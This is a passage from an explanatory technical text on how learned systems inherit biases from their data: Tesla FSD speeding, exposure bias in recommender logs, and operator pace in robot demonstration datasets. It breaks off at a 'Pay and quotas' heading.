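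This choice, which the employees attributed to Tesla, would mainly make the software more competent on some roads than on others. It would give the software a preference only if the favoured drivers shared one. For example, if they complained about hesitation much more often than about speeding, Tesla would fix hesitation first and the car would become bolder everywhere. But the employees' accounts are about places and don't show that this happened.

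### Speeding as a low priority

Reuters interviewed nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer for an investigation that Carrier Management carried in May 2026. Five of the former employees said clips regularly showed cars speeding while using FSD, and engineers and others above them treated the speeding as a low priority. One labeller had seen a car travelling at 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

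Four former employees said managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project dealt with railway crossings, after reports that Teslas had failed to stop at them. Their account fits the earlier claims about influencers, though Reuters and Business Insider may have spoken to some of the same people.

The reporters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer their detailed questions. The labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, which would have included many failures, so we can't tell from their accounts how often FSD speeds. Five people described regular speeding, which is better evidence than the single report of a car at 60 mph, but they were anonymous colleagues and their accounts may not be independent.

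When regulators objected to incomplete stops, Tesla trained the network to stop fully, even though its drivers often didn't. According to the labellers, Tesla put less effort into correcting speeding. The network had copied speeding from human drivers, and giving it a low priority helped keep it in the software. Once engineers know about a copied habit and leave it alone, the habit is partly their choice.

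The speeding could also reinforce itself, because these clips came from cars that FSD was driving. If Tesla trained on some of them without correcting the speed, the next version would copy the previous version's speeding as well as human drivers' speeding.

### Faster driving as a setting

In October 2025, NHTSA questioned Tesla about its "Mad Max" mode. Tesla describes the mode as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its Hurry mode (Engadget, *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*). *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Tesla reposted a message recommending the mode to people running late. One of the labellers told Reuters that after the mode arrived, cars regularly exceeded speed limits by 20 to 30 mph.

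The best explanation for that increase is that Tesla offered a faster mode as a setting and customers selected it. NHTSA asked the company for more information, but also said that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

Rolling stops in this mode are harder to explain, because a network can detect a stop sign and still have learned to roll past it from the drivers it was trained on. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relays reports of cars that drove at least 15 mph over the limit and failed to stop at stop signs. It argues that the software must be breaking the law deliberately because Tesla's cameras can read the signs, but being able to read them does not show that the violations are deliberate.

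The description of the mode mentions speed and lane changes but not missed stops. If Tesla built the mode from recordings of hurried drivers, the software could have learned their rolling stops along with their speed, much as it did the signalling habit in the earlier example. Tesla could also have loosened a written limit on the car's behaviour at junctions. Comparing the same car at the same stop signs in each mode would show whether the mode affects stopping, but finding out why would require access to the software or its training data.

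The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, asked the European Commission and EU member states to reject two of FSD's speed functions. One is the speed offset, a setting that lets the car exceed the limit by a margin. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argues that the offset is illegal. As with Mad Max, Tesla built in any speeding that the offset causes.

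### Copied speed or the wrong limit

Some speeding has a third possible cause, which is that the software has the wrong speed limit. Each cause should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | What the car's speed should follow |
|---|---|
| Copying drivers | The usual speed of traffic on that kind of road, even when the software has the right limit |
| A product setting | The selected mode or offset, with a change when the driver switches it |
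| A wrong limit | The limit that the software has registered |

A Belgian test points mainly to the last cause. In July 2026, Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove about 400 km with FSD over three days. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* that the car broke the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h segments, averaging 44 km/h, and on 42% of the residential streets with a 20 km/h limit.

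In most of the 30 km/h zones, the car's screen showed a limit of 50 km/h. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) adds that this often happened even though the screen also showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs. If the planner used the limit shown on the screen, a car travelling at 44 km/h was within that limit.

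Copying could still have contributed, since 44 km/h may be how fast people drive on those streets. It would help to separate the segments where the screen showed 30 km/h from those where it showed 50, because speeding where it showed 30 could not be due to a wrong limit. The test was small, and a campaign group chose the streets. But the group also credited FSD with yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, often before it had to, which makes the report look less one-sided.

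The car also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. In most places a driver may pass a cyclist when there is room, so a network trained mostly on driving from such places could do this without any general preference for breaking rules.

Tesla did not respond when Reuters asked about the Belgian test. Earlier that month it had said in a study that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. Copying human drivers would produce this pattern, but so would a written instruction to keep pace with nearby cars. In the study, Tesla also treats other drivers' behaviour as the standard for how fast to go. That is defensible, since a car much slower than the traffic around it can be a hazard, but it makes matching traffic a policy that Tesla defends and not just something its network picked up.

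Sweden and France had raised concerns about speeding before EU countries were due to vote on approving FSD. Countries that had already approved it said drivers remain responsible for obeying the law. The Dutch regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, said it would consider the Belgian report as part of its monitoring.

### What US investigators have asked

NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas in October 2025. By December it had received 62 complaints and 14 of the reports that companies must file about certain crashes, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The violations listed in the request include running red lights, entering oncoming lanes, going straight from turn-only lanes and disobeying signals at railway crossings, but not speeding.

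Copying is a poor explanation for much of this, because few people drive into oncoming traffic on purpose. For each crash, the letter required Tesla to report how the software classified the relevant signals, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, and what the car planned to do. This evidence could help settle the matter. If the software recognized a red light but planned to continue, the fault lay in the choice of action. If it mistook the red light for green, better demonstrations of stopping at red would not have helped.

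In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of exceeding speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records no crashes and estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA had not decided whether to open a full investigation when Claims Journal published *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

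Some of these robotaxis are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla can't attribute their speed to a driver who selected a fast mode or failed to intervene. The speed could have come from the training data or from a setting Tesla chose. The software may also have failed to detect that the school-zone limit was in force, since these limits often apply only at certain times.

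## Past recommendations and clicks in recommender logs

A recommender system selects and orders films, posts or products for each user, and on a video site or in an online shop it chooses most of what the user sees. Its log records what users then clicked, watched or rated, and engineers train the next version on that log. Because both the users and the earlier recommender shaped the data, a new model can learn the earlier system's priorities along with the users' tastes.

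Researchers often write a recorded response Y as a product, as Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*:

Y = O · R

Exposure, O, is 1 if the user saw the item and 0 if not. Relevance, R, is 1 if the user would respond well to the item and 0 if not. A click happens only when both are 1, so a missing click can mean that the user wasn't interested or never saw the item.

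### Two equally popular films

Suppose a site has 1,000 users and offers a thriller and a comedy. Half the people shown either film click on it. The site shows the thriller to 900 people and the comedy to 100, so the thriller gets 450 clicks and the comedy gets 50.

A model that recommends films in proportion to their clicks will pick the thriller nine times in ten, and one that always picks the most-clicked film will never pick the comedy. The users had no such preference. The old system may have favoured the thriller because a studio paid for promotion or because an engineer wanted new releases near the top, and the new model inherits the effect whatever the reason.

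Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each response by its propensity, the probability that the log would contain it. Here the propensity is the chance that a user was shown the film, 0.9 for the thriller and 0.1 for the comedy. The corrected counts are 450/0.9 = 500 and 50/0.1 = 500, the number of clicks each film would have received if everyone had been shown it.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, borrowed the method from medical statistics, where doctors also choose who receives a treatment. For U users and I items, they estimate a recommender's average error as

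R̂ = (1/(U·I)) Σ δ(u,i)/P(u,i)

The sum covers only the pairs of user u and item i that appear in the log. δ(u,i) is the error on a pair, and P(u,i) is its propensity. The estimate is right on average because a pair with propensity P appears in the log a fraction P of the time, and its error is weighted by 1/P when it does. Its expected contribution is therefore δ, the same as if the log were complete.

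The correction makes estimates noisier. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points for the thriller's estimated appeal of 50%, which is based on 900 viewers, and 5 points for the comedy's, which is based on 100. With only one comedy viewer, the correction would count 1,000 clicks if that user clicked and zero otherwise.

The proof also requires every propensity to be above zero. Suppose the site has a western that it never listed for anyone. The western is then outside the support of the data, and weighting can't correct for this because the log contains no responses to the western. The data fit equally well whether everyone would love it or nobody would.

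### Choosing the worse recommender

To build a test in which they knew every rating, Schnabel and colleagues took a small set of film ratings and filled in the missing ones with a model. They then revealed about 5% of the result, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to be revealed than a four- or five-star one, which roughly reproduces the skew in real ratings.

They then compared several deliberately flawed predictors. One was correct except that it gave five stars to many films that users would have given one star. Another made the same number of mistakes, but on films that users would have given four.

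| Predictor's mistake | True average error | Plain average over visible ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films predicted as five-star | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films predicted as five-star | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

An engineer who relied on the plain average would choose the predictor that recommends films people hate, because the log rarely contains their opinions of those films.

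In this test, the team knew the propensities because it had set them. On a real site, users also decide what to look at and rate, so engineers have to estimate the propensities. If the engineer in the earlier example believed that 200 people had seen the comedy, the corrected count would be 250 instead of 500. But the estimates need not be perfect. When Schnabel and colleagues deliberately made theirs less accurate, the weighted method never did worse than the plain average.

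### What a MovieLens rating records

Many researchers test recommenders on ratings from MovieLens, a film site that a university research group runs. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, examined how the site collects those ratings. A new user first divides points among groups of films. The site then lists well-known films that fit those points until the user has rated 15. After that it draws on a much larger pool and, by default, looks for films similar to those the user has already rated. The user's ratings on each page affect which films the next page lists.

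Fan and colleagues studied 24,812 people who each gave at least 35 ratings between 2015 and 2018. About 49% gave all their ratings in one day, and 86% within five days. They were recalling films they had watched over many years, so the order of their ratings follows the site's lists more than the order in which they watched the films.

The audit tested whether this matters for models that predict a user's next film from the sequence so far. The team trained three such models on the original sequences and again on shuffled ones, leaving the film to predict unchanged. Shuffling reduced how often the correct film appeared in the models' top ten by between 42% and 52%. For the best model, the rate fell from 13.8% to 7.2%.

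Fan and colleagues conclude that these models do well largely because they pick up the pattern of the site's own recommender. The experiment fits that explanation but can't rule out that people remember related films together, which would also put information into the order that shuffling would destroy. A record of every page the site displayed would help separate the two explanations, but the dataset doesn't include one, so researchers can't calculate the true chance of exposure for these ratings either.

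Users' tastes also appear stable. Nearly 90% of a user's first 15 ratings, and about 74% of the last 15, were for films in that user's three favourite genres. But the team identified the favourite genres from those same first 15 ratings, which inflates the 90% figure. The site had also chosen films to match the user's starting points and earlier ratings, which may explain some of the stability.

### Showing items at random

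Showing people random items is the surest way to learn what they think of items they wouldn't normally see. Companies rarely do this because, as Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset*, random recommendations annoy users and reduce revenue.

Even so, a few public datasets exist. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes the survey of radio listeners behind Yahoo! R3. Schnabel and colleagues made Coat by paying people to shop in a mock online store. Two others come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. For *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected a nearly complete table of users and videos, and for *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) inserted random videos into people's feeds.

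| Dataset | Users | Items | Responses to random or near-complete exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 5,400 | 1,000 songs | 54,000 |
| Coat | 290 | 300 coats | 4,640 |
| KuaiRec | 1,411 | 3,327 videos | 4,676,570 |
| KuaiRand | 27,285 | 7,583 videos | 1,186,059 |

In Yahoo's 2006 survey, each listener rated ten randomly chosen songs. High ratings were many times rarer among these songs than among those the same people had chosen to rate. When asked, 65% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. A missing rating therefore more often means indifference than dislike.

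The survey sampled only songs that already had at least 500 ratings. It can correct for listeners' choices among fairly well-known songs, but not among songs that the station hardly ever played, which have the same problem as the western.

Schnabel and colleagues tested weighting on real people's ratings, using both older datasets. They trained models on the ratings that people had chosen to give and tested them on the random ones. Weighting reduced the average squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 on the Yahoo data and from 1.202 to 1.093 on Coat. For Yahoo, they estimated the propensities using 5% of the random ratings, which they had set aside. For Coat, they used no random ratings and estimated the propensities from facts such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. The method that produced the larger gain therefore needed some random ratings, but the datasets differ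 in too many other ways to prove that those ratings made the difference.

### Complete data and ordinary logs

To build KuaiRec, the researchers picked users who had already watched many of the same videos, then added the videos each user hadn't watched to their feed over 15 days. The resulting table of users and videos is 99.6% complete, with gaps where users had blocked certain creators. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for overlap favours popular videos.

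Researchers who had nearly all users' responses to a set of videos hid some of the responses to see how the gaps affect a test of recommenders. They simulated users for eight recommenders, four of which can ask questions before suggesting videos. When the visible responses were mainly to popular videos, a recommender that always suggests the most popular videos scored well, but its score fell as the researchers revealed more responses. A recommender that suggests the most widely liked videos did well when the visible responses favoured liked videos. Most of the other recommenders kept their rankings when the simulated user wanted one particular video. When any of several videos would do, the rankings changed even if the researchers had hidden responses at random.

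A new recommender can therefore score higher on a log because it resembles the old one. This affects which models researchers choose, as well as what those models learn, because most researchers compare models on held-out parts of an ordinary log.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked how often offline comparisons pick the right model. They ranked 97 model configurations on MovieLens and 123 on KuaiRec, once with the ordinary log and once with much denser data. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. On MovieLens, where 51 users had judged a large pool of films, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29 for the target the team considered most practical. On KuaiRec, τ was negative for every test design, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59,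 so models that ranked higher on the log tended to rank lower on KuaiRec's nearly complete table.

Exposure may not be the only cause. Parajuli and colleagues point out that some of their models treated watch time as a rating, and that they couldn't split the KuaiRec data by date. The log also leaves out every user-video pair in the nearly complete table, to keep training and test data apart. As a result, a model gets no credit in the ordinary test for recommending one of the table's 3,327 videos to one of its 1,411 users, however much the user enjoyed the video.

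KuaiRand is closer to normal use. For about two weeks in 2022, Kuaishou sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one, without telling users. The company keeps the probability of replacement secret for commercial reasons. The average user in the data saw about 43 random videos, compared with nearly 12,000 ordinary recommendations over a month. The researchers dropped anyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which reduced the number of users from more than 200,000 to 27,285 and presumably left mostly heavy users.

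The random videos came from a pool of 7,583, while the ordinary feeds drew on 32 million, so most of the catalogue remains untested. But testing a single item can require few people. If the site in the earlier example listed its western for 100 randomly chosen people, it could estimate the film's appeal to within about ten percentage points.

### What else was on the screen

Random insertion controls how often an item appears but not which items appear beside it. Suppose people choose courses in proportion to their appeal, and one course has an appeal score of 3. Shown with three courses that each score 1, it gets 3/(3+1+1+1), or 50% of choices. Shown with three courses that also score 3, it gets 25%. The same course, with the same appeal, gets twice as many clicks when the courses beside it are less appealing.

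*The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues, 2024) tested both effects on people. Each participant made 40 choices, each among four educational courses from a catalogue of 100. The researchers split the catalogue in half and, for some of the choices, showed five courses from one half more often than the rest. They then trained models on versions of the data that differed only in exposure and compared how the models ranked the courses for other users.

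When those five courses appeared 3.2 times as often, ordinary models ranked them up to 17 places too high out of 50. These models learn by comparing each chosen item with random items the user didn't choose, whether or not the user saw them. Two methods designed to remove bias cut the error by about a third. Another removed most of the error, but its recommendations were little better than chance, perhaps because the team had to adapt it to the unusual data.

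Discrete choice models, which compare the chosen item with the alternatives actually on the screen, showed almost no bias. The best-known one gives item j the probability

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ)

where V is how much the user values an item and the sum covers the items on offer. The pull in the example above is exp(V). Changing only the strength of the competition moved courses by 8 to 10 places in the ordinary models, and only choice models that take in the whole set of alternatives avoided it.

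Krause and colleagues caution that they picked the degree of overexposure themselves, so the 17 places are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a real site, where exposure can be far more unequal. The remedy also depends on knowing how people choose. In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) compare two choice models that both predict an 88.1% to 11.9% split between a strong option and a weak one. When a third option is added, the weak option's share falls to 9.0% in one model and 5.3% in the other. An engineer who assumes the wrong model will misjudge what users like. Krause and Oosterhuis propose learning the pattern of choice from the data as well, which worked in their tests on synthetic users.

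Designers of recommender logs should record everything on the screen, including what the user passed over, because no later method can reconstruct those alternatives from clicks alone.

### Bias after many retrainings

Each new recommender produces the log for the next one. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DPR*, describe this loop with an equation for each item's share of exposure, O, after retraining number t:

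Oₜ(i) = R(i) · Oₜ₋₁(i) / Σⱼ R(j) · Oₜ₋₁(j)

Here R(i) is the item's total appeal to users. An item's new share is proportional to its clicks in the last round, which equal its old share times its appeal. The table applies the equation to the two films, starting with the thriller at a 90% share.

| Appeal (thriller / comedy) | Thriller's share after 10 retrainings | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
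| 50% / 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 55% / 50% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% / 55% | 78% | 45% | 7% |

If people like the films equally, the original bias stays forever but doesn't grow. If they slightly prefer the thriller, its advantage compounds. If they slightly prefer the comedy, the loop eventually corrects the old system's mistake, but the comedy takes 24 retrainings to gain the lead, and the thriller then nearly disappears even though half of the viewers like it. Either slight preference leads to a large difference in exposure. If the system always showed the most-clicked film, the comedy would disappear after one retraining, however much people liked it.

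Giving items more equal exposure doesn't always improve recommendations. As Xu, Xu and colleagues mixed more of the random Coat ratings into a model's training data, its accuracy rose at first and then fell. They argue that popularity carries some real information, because many people will like a coat that is in fashion. That is plausible, but 290 shoppers are too few to establish it.

In *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation*, Mansoury and Mobasher (2023) ran a recommendation loop for 600 rounds on MovieLens data, comparing a standard recommender with two corrected versions. The first version spread exposure evenly within each round but ignored earlier rounds. It distributed exposure more evenly than the standard recommender, but some items still accumulated far more than others because the same few could fill the available places each time. The second version also accounted for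 each item's past exposure, and it spread exposure more evenly over the long run. Both corrections reduced accuracy only slightly.

The simulated users in that study had no preferences among films. Their chance of clicking an item depended only on its position, falling by about 39% with each place down the list, so nothing could steer the system back towards films that people prefer. Fan and colleagues cite another simulation, which examined four possible causes of popularity bias. The main causes were unequal audience sizes and the model's own bias, and the closed loop mattered less.

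All of this evidence about repeated retraining comes from equations and simulations. A platform could test the effects of retraining directly by keeping two small groups of users, one whose responses never enter the training data and one whose recommendations stay partly random. It could then compare what several generations of models recommend to each group.

### Clicks that users regret

Even a perfect correction for exposure shows only what people click on when they have the chance. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question whether that is the right target. They model a user who has both impulsive preferences for whatever is attractive now and considered preferences that take the future into account. The platform in their model aims only to make users better off, but all it can observe is engagement, such as clicks and time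 spent.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Someone opens an app to read one post worth 3 units to them. Every further post lowers the session's value by 0.5, because they would rather be doing something else. After each post, they continue on impulse with probability p, and otherwise they act on their considered judgment and close the app. An average session then has 1/(1 − p) posts and is worth 3 − 0.5·p/(1 − p) units.

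| Chance that impulse continues the session | Average posts per session | Value of a session to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 10 | −1.5 |

An engineer who makes posts harder to put down would see sessions lengthen from two posts to nearly seven, while the user gets steadily less from them. In the last row, the user's considered side knows that opening the app will end badly and deletes it, so use drops to zero without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues derive both patterns in their fuller model, where sessions can be long but of little value and engagement can climb until people suddenly quit.

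Engagement can also rise because the content improves. If the engineer changed the later posts so that each was worth 0.5 instead of −0.5, the considered side would choose to keep reading, and the session would be longer and worth more. Longer sessions look the same in the log in either case. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whether more engagement is good for users depends on which features of the content changed to produce it.

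A model trained to predict engagement would learn to prefer whatever content people find hard to stop consuming, even though nobody had asked for that. Steinhardt and Evans raised the same problem with the example of a smoker, whose behaviour is consistent with both addiction and enjoyment.

An app's design can make its logs a weaker record of what users chose. Kuaishou's most common screen plays each video automatically, so users can start watching without deciding to. KuaiRec counts a video as liked if the user watched it for more than twice its length. The paper describes this as a strong sign of preference, on the advice of the company's analysts, and uses it because users press the "like" button too rarely. It may well be a good sign, but the researchers decided that it was without asking the users in the dataset.

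### Asking people what they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement on Twitter (now X) with what users said about the posts. In early 2023, they collected the posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking put at the top of people's feeds and the posts those people would have seen in chronological order, then asked them about the posts.

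The ranking favoured emotional political posts, especially those that were angry or hostile to the other side. Readers said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking had picked. Because the comparison used the same people at the same time, differences between users can't explain the result. But the baseline, a chronological feed, has its own bias towards accounts that post often.

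The team also re-ranked the posts by whether people said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own political side, so a feed based on people's answers could have drawbacks too.

A common reply to such studies is that people's answers are no more reliable than their clicks. People may ask for serious news because it sounds respectable, or may be unable to predict what they will enjoy. The Yahoo listeners mostly rated songs they loved or hated, which suggests that people who choose to answer may also be unusual.

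In the same survey, Marlin and colleagues found about 1,700 cases in which a listener rated a song they had already rated while using the radio service, and the two ratings generally agreed. This is some evidence that listeners answer consistently. However, rating a 30-second clip is easier than saying how one wants to spend an evening, and people can consistently give answers that flatter them.

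If people keep clicking on something they say they don't want, a platform could let them turn it off and see whether they do and leave it off. This would record a considered choice, which ordinary logs rarely contain, so the platform wouldn't have to rely only on clicks or only on what people say.

### Sequences of actions and requests for better ones

Many recommenders now learn from the whole sequence of a user's actions. Krause and Oosterhuis note that BERT4Rec and many similar models are trained to predict the user's next interaction with a softmax loss, which is the behaviour cloning loss with items in place of actions. The KuaiRand paper cites work in which models that used very long histories achieved higher click-through rates than earlier models limited to a few hundred items. A longer history gives a model more evidence of a user's lasting interests, but it also contains more of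 the old system's choices, and a higher click-through rate doesn't show which of the two helped.

Engineers could instead condition such a model on a good session, using outcome conditioning as in the Decision Transformer. The effect on its recommendations follows from the conditioning rule. Suppose 80% of the videos in a feed are short clips and 20% are documentaries, and users watch whatever they are shown. A long session follows 30% of the clips and 10% of the documentaries. Users later call the session worthwhile after 20% of the clips and 60% of the documentaries.

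| Request | Share of clips recommended |
|---|---|
| none (plain cloning) | 80% |
| long session | 92% |
| worthwhile session | 57% |
| worthwhile session, after correcting for exposure | 25% |

Asking for a long session increases the share of clips in the recommendations. Asking for a worthwhile session reduces it, but clips still make up more than half, because the old feed showed them four times as often as documentaries. Documentaries get the larger share that users' answers support only when the engineer also divides by exposure.

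Conditioning on a return doesn't correct for exposure, and whether it corrects for impulse depends on the label. It can also favor luck, as in the gambling tasks. Some sessions, for example, are long only because the user was stuck on a delayed train. No requested return can make up for missing data on videos the old feed never showed, such as the western.

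## The pace and skill of people who operate robots for training data

The goal of a robot demonstration is usually clearer than the goal behind a user's click, because someone sets a task, such as fitting a nut over a rod, and pays a person to do it. But the recording also reflects that person's pace, skill and equipment, and a robot that copies it can inherit them.

A teleoperator controls a robot remotely to record demonstrations. Some hold a controller or joystick, while others wear a virtual reality (VR) headset or an exoskeleton that follows their arms. Software turns their movements into commands for the robot and stores each command with the robot's current camera images and joint positions. A model trained by behavioral cloning learns to predict the command from those images and positions. If the software stores 20 commands a second and the operator waits half a second for a lagging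 video, the dataset gains ten examples in which doing nothing is treated as the right action.

### Six operators with different experience

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) released robomimic, a collection of recorded robot demonstrations, with their paper *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. For several simulated tasks, six people each recorded 50 demonstrations through RoboTurk, a platform for controlling robots remotely. The team labelled two experienced operators "Better", two adequate ones "Okay" and two inexperienced ones "Worse".

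In the task called Can, a robot arm moves a drinks can from a large bin into a smaller one. In Square, it picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod, which takes more precision. The table gives the success rates of a clone that takes recent history into account, trained on 100 demonstrations from each pair of operators.

| Operators | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 99.3% | 66.0% |
| Okay | 95.3% | 45.3% |
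| Worse | 92.0% | 39.3% |

On all 300 Square demonstrations, which mix skill levels, offline reinforcement learning did worse than cloning, even though a reward for finishing lets it favour the good recordings. CQL, the conservative method from earlier sections, succeeded 0.7% of the time and BCQ, another offline method, 14.0%, compared with 78.0% for the clone with memory. BCQ had beaten the same clone on recordings of computer programs doing simpler tasks, so results from simulated collectors may not carry over to people.

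### What a slow demonstration is worth

Robomimic compares its groups by success within a time limit, 25 seconds for these two tasks. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* how much of the gap between operators comes from that limit. On Square, the Worse operators' recordings are on average 1.93 times as long as the Better operators', and 13 of the Worse operators' 100 recordings run past 25 seconds.

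The team used the Better and Worse operators and left out the Okay ones. For Square, it trained clones on eight dataset sizes between 12 and 100 demonstrations and on five mixtures, from all Better to all Worse. It repeated each combination 12 or 24 times with different random choices, for a total of 768 clones. Each clone attempted the task from the same 100 starting positions for up to 200 seconds. The team recorded when each attempt first succeeded, so it could score the same attempts under any shorter time limit.

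To compare datasets, Guo and colleagues fitted a line for each mixture:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = c + β ln N

Here q is the success rate and N the number of demonstrations. Every mixture has its own constant c, but all share the slope β. The data multiple k is the factor by which a dataset must be larger than an all-Better one to give the same success rate:

k = exp((c_Better − c_mixture)/β)

With the 25-second limit on Square, k for the all-Worse set is 1.55, so it takes about 62 Worse demonstrations to match 40 Better ones. The table shows how k changes when the robot gets more time.

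| Training set | 25 seconds | 100 seconds | 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, all Worse | 1.55 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Can, all Worse | 1.88 | 1.61 | 1.58 |

Most of the gap on Square disappears when the time limit is raised from 25 to 100 seconds, because policies trained on Worse demonstrations often need more than 25 seconds to succeed. With 100 demonstrations, their success rate rises from 35% to 52%, while the rate for policies trained only on Better demonstrations rises from 55% to 57%.

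Dropping the nut and trying again explains only part of the delay. Guo and colleagues also timed attempts that succeeded with a single grasp, measuring from grasp to goal. Worse operators took 1.74 times as long as Better ones, and policies trained on Worse operators took 1.95 times as long as those trained on Better ones. The margins of error overlap, so it is unclear whether the policies exaggerated the slowness, but they clearly inherited it. A diffusion policy, which has a different design, gave similar results. Trained on 100 Worse demonstrations, it succeeded 62% of the time within 25 seconds and 75% within 100 seconds, close to the 76% for its counterpart trained only on Better demonstrations.

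It's hard to tell whether the Worse operators were slow because they lacked skill or because they were being careful. They were inexperienced, and they had to grasp the nut again in 19 of 100 demonstrations, compared with 2 of 100 for the Better pair, which suggests a lack of skill. But pauses explain little of the extra length of their demonstrations, and a person who moves slowly with the nut in the gripper may be taking care. The recordings look the same either way, and a robot trained on them would move the same way too.

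On Can, more time closed only about a quarter of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale. The all-Worse policies were slow there too, but most of their disadvantage came from attempts that failed even with four times as long to finish.

These results come from four people and two simulated tasks, and the shared slope is an approximation. On Square at 25 seconds, the lines suggest that the multiple grew by about 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations, though with a wide margin of error. It would therefore be rash to apply 1.55 to a company's hundreds of thousands of recordings.

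### When slowness counts as a flaw

The 25-second limit is a convention of the benchmark, and it determines whether a slow success counts. A policy that takes 30 seconds to place the nut gets the same score as one that throws it on the floor. If the limit were 100 seconds, the 30-second policy would get the same score as one that takes 8 seconds.

Neither limit is right for every use. A robot that takes 30 seconds per part can't keep up with a conveyor that delivers one every 20 seconds, but that pace is fine for tidying a kitchen overnight, and slow movement may be preferable around people. Whoever sets the limit is therefore deciding how much speed matters, perhaps without meaning to. If a team applies the limit to its recordings, it also affects the data. Discarding every Square demonstration over 25 seconds would remove 13 from the Worse operators and none from the Better ones.

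Guo and colleagues recommend that researchers report either success at several time limits or throughput, the number of successes divided by total running time, counting each failed attempt as taking the full time limit. Slowness still lowers throughput. With a limit of 100 seconds per attempt, the all-Worse Square policies achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of time than the all-Better ones.

### Mixing fast and slow operators

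Suppose each demonstration keeps its own value when a team pools two groups. At 25 seconds on Square, a Worse demonstration is worth about 0.65 (1/1.55) of a Better one. The average demonstration in a half-and-half set is then worth 0.5 + 0.5/1.55 = 0.82, so a team should need 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as with an all-Better set. The actual figure was 1.37 times as many, 13% more than predicted. To match 40 Better demonstrations, a team would need about 55 mixed ones instead of the predicted 49.

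Extra time doesn't remove this penalty. At 100 seconds, the mixed set's measured multiple is 1.19, again 13% above the prediction (1.05) and also higher than the all-Worse set's 1.11. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, mixed policies succeeded 47% of the time and all-Worse policies 52%, so replacing half the beginners' recordings with experts' made the robot slightly less successful.

Guo and colleagues checked one possible cause. Robomimic's training software picks moments at random from all the recordings, so a demonstration that lasts twice as long supplies twice as many examples, and slower operators have more influence on a clone. Worse operators recorded half the demonstrations in the mixed set but supplied 66% of its training examples. The team retrained 576 policies, half of them with software that gave every demonstration equal weight. The extra penalty was 14% with equal weight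 and 15% without, so the unequal weights don't explain the penalty.

A more likely explanation, which Guo and colleagues credit to earlier work, is that operators who move at different speeds give the model conflicting examples of what to do in the same situation. This fits their finding that, with 40 demonstrations, policies trained on a single Better operator outperformed policies trained on both together. The number of demonstrations needed also depended heavily on which operators were paired. One pairing of a Better and a Worse operator needed about 32% more than predicted, while another needed about 21% fewer. The 13% is an average over these particular operators, so another team could get quite a different figure.

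Slow recordings can still be useful. When Guo and colleagues added Worse demonstrations to a Better set of the same size, success went up every time.

### Pay and quotas

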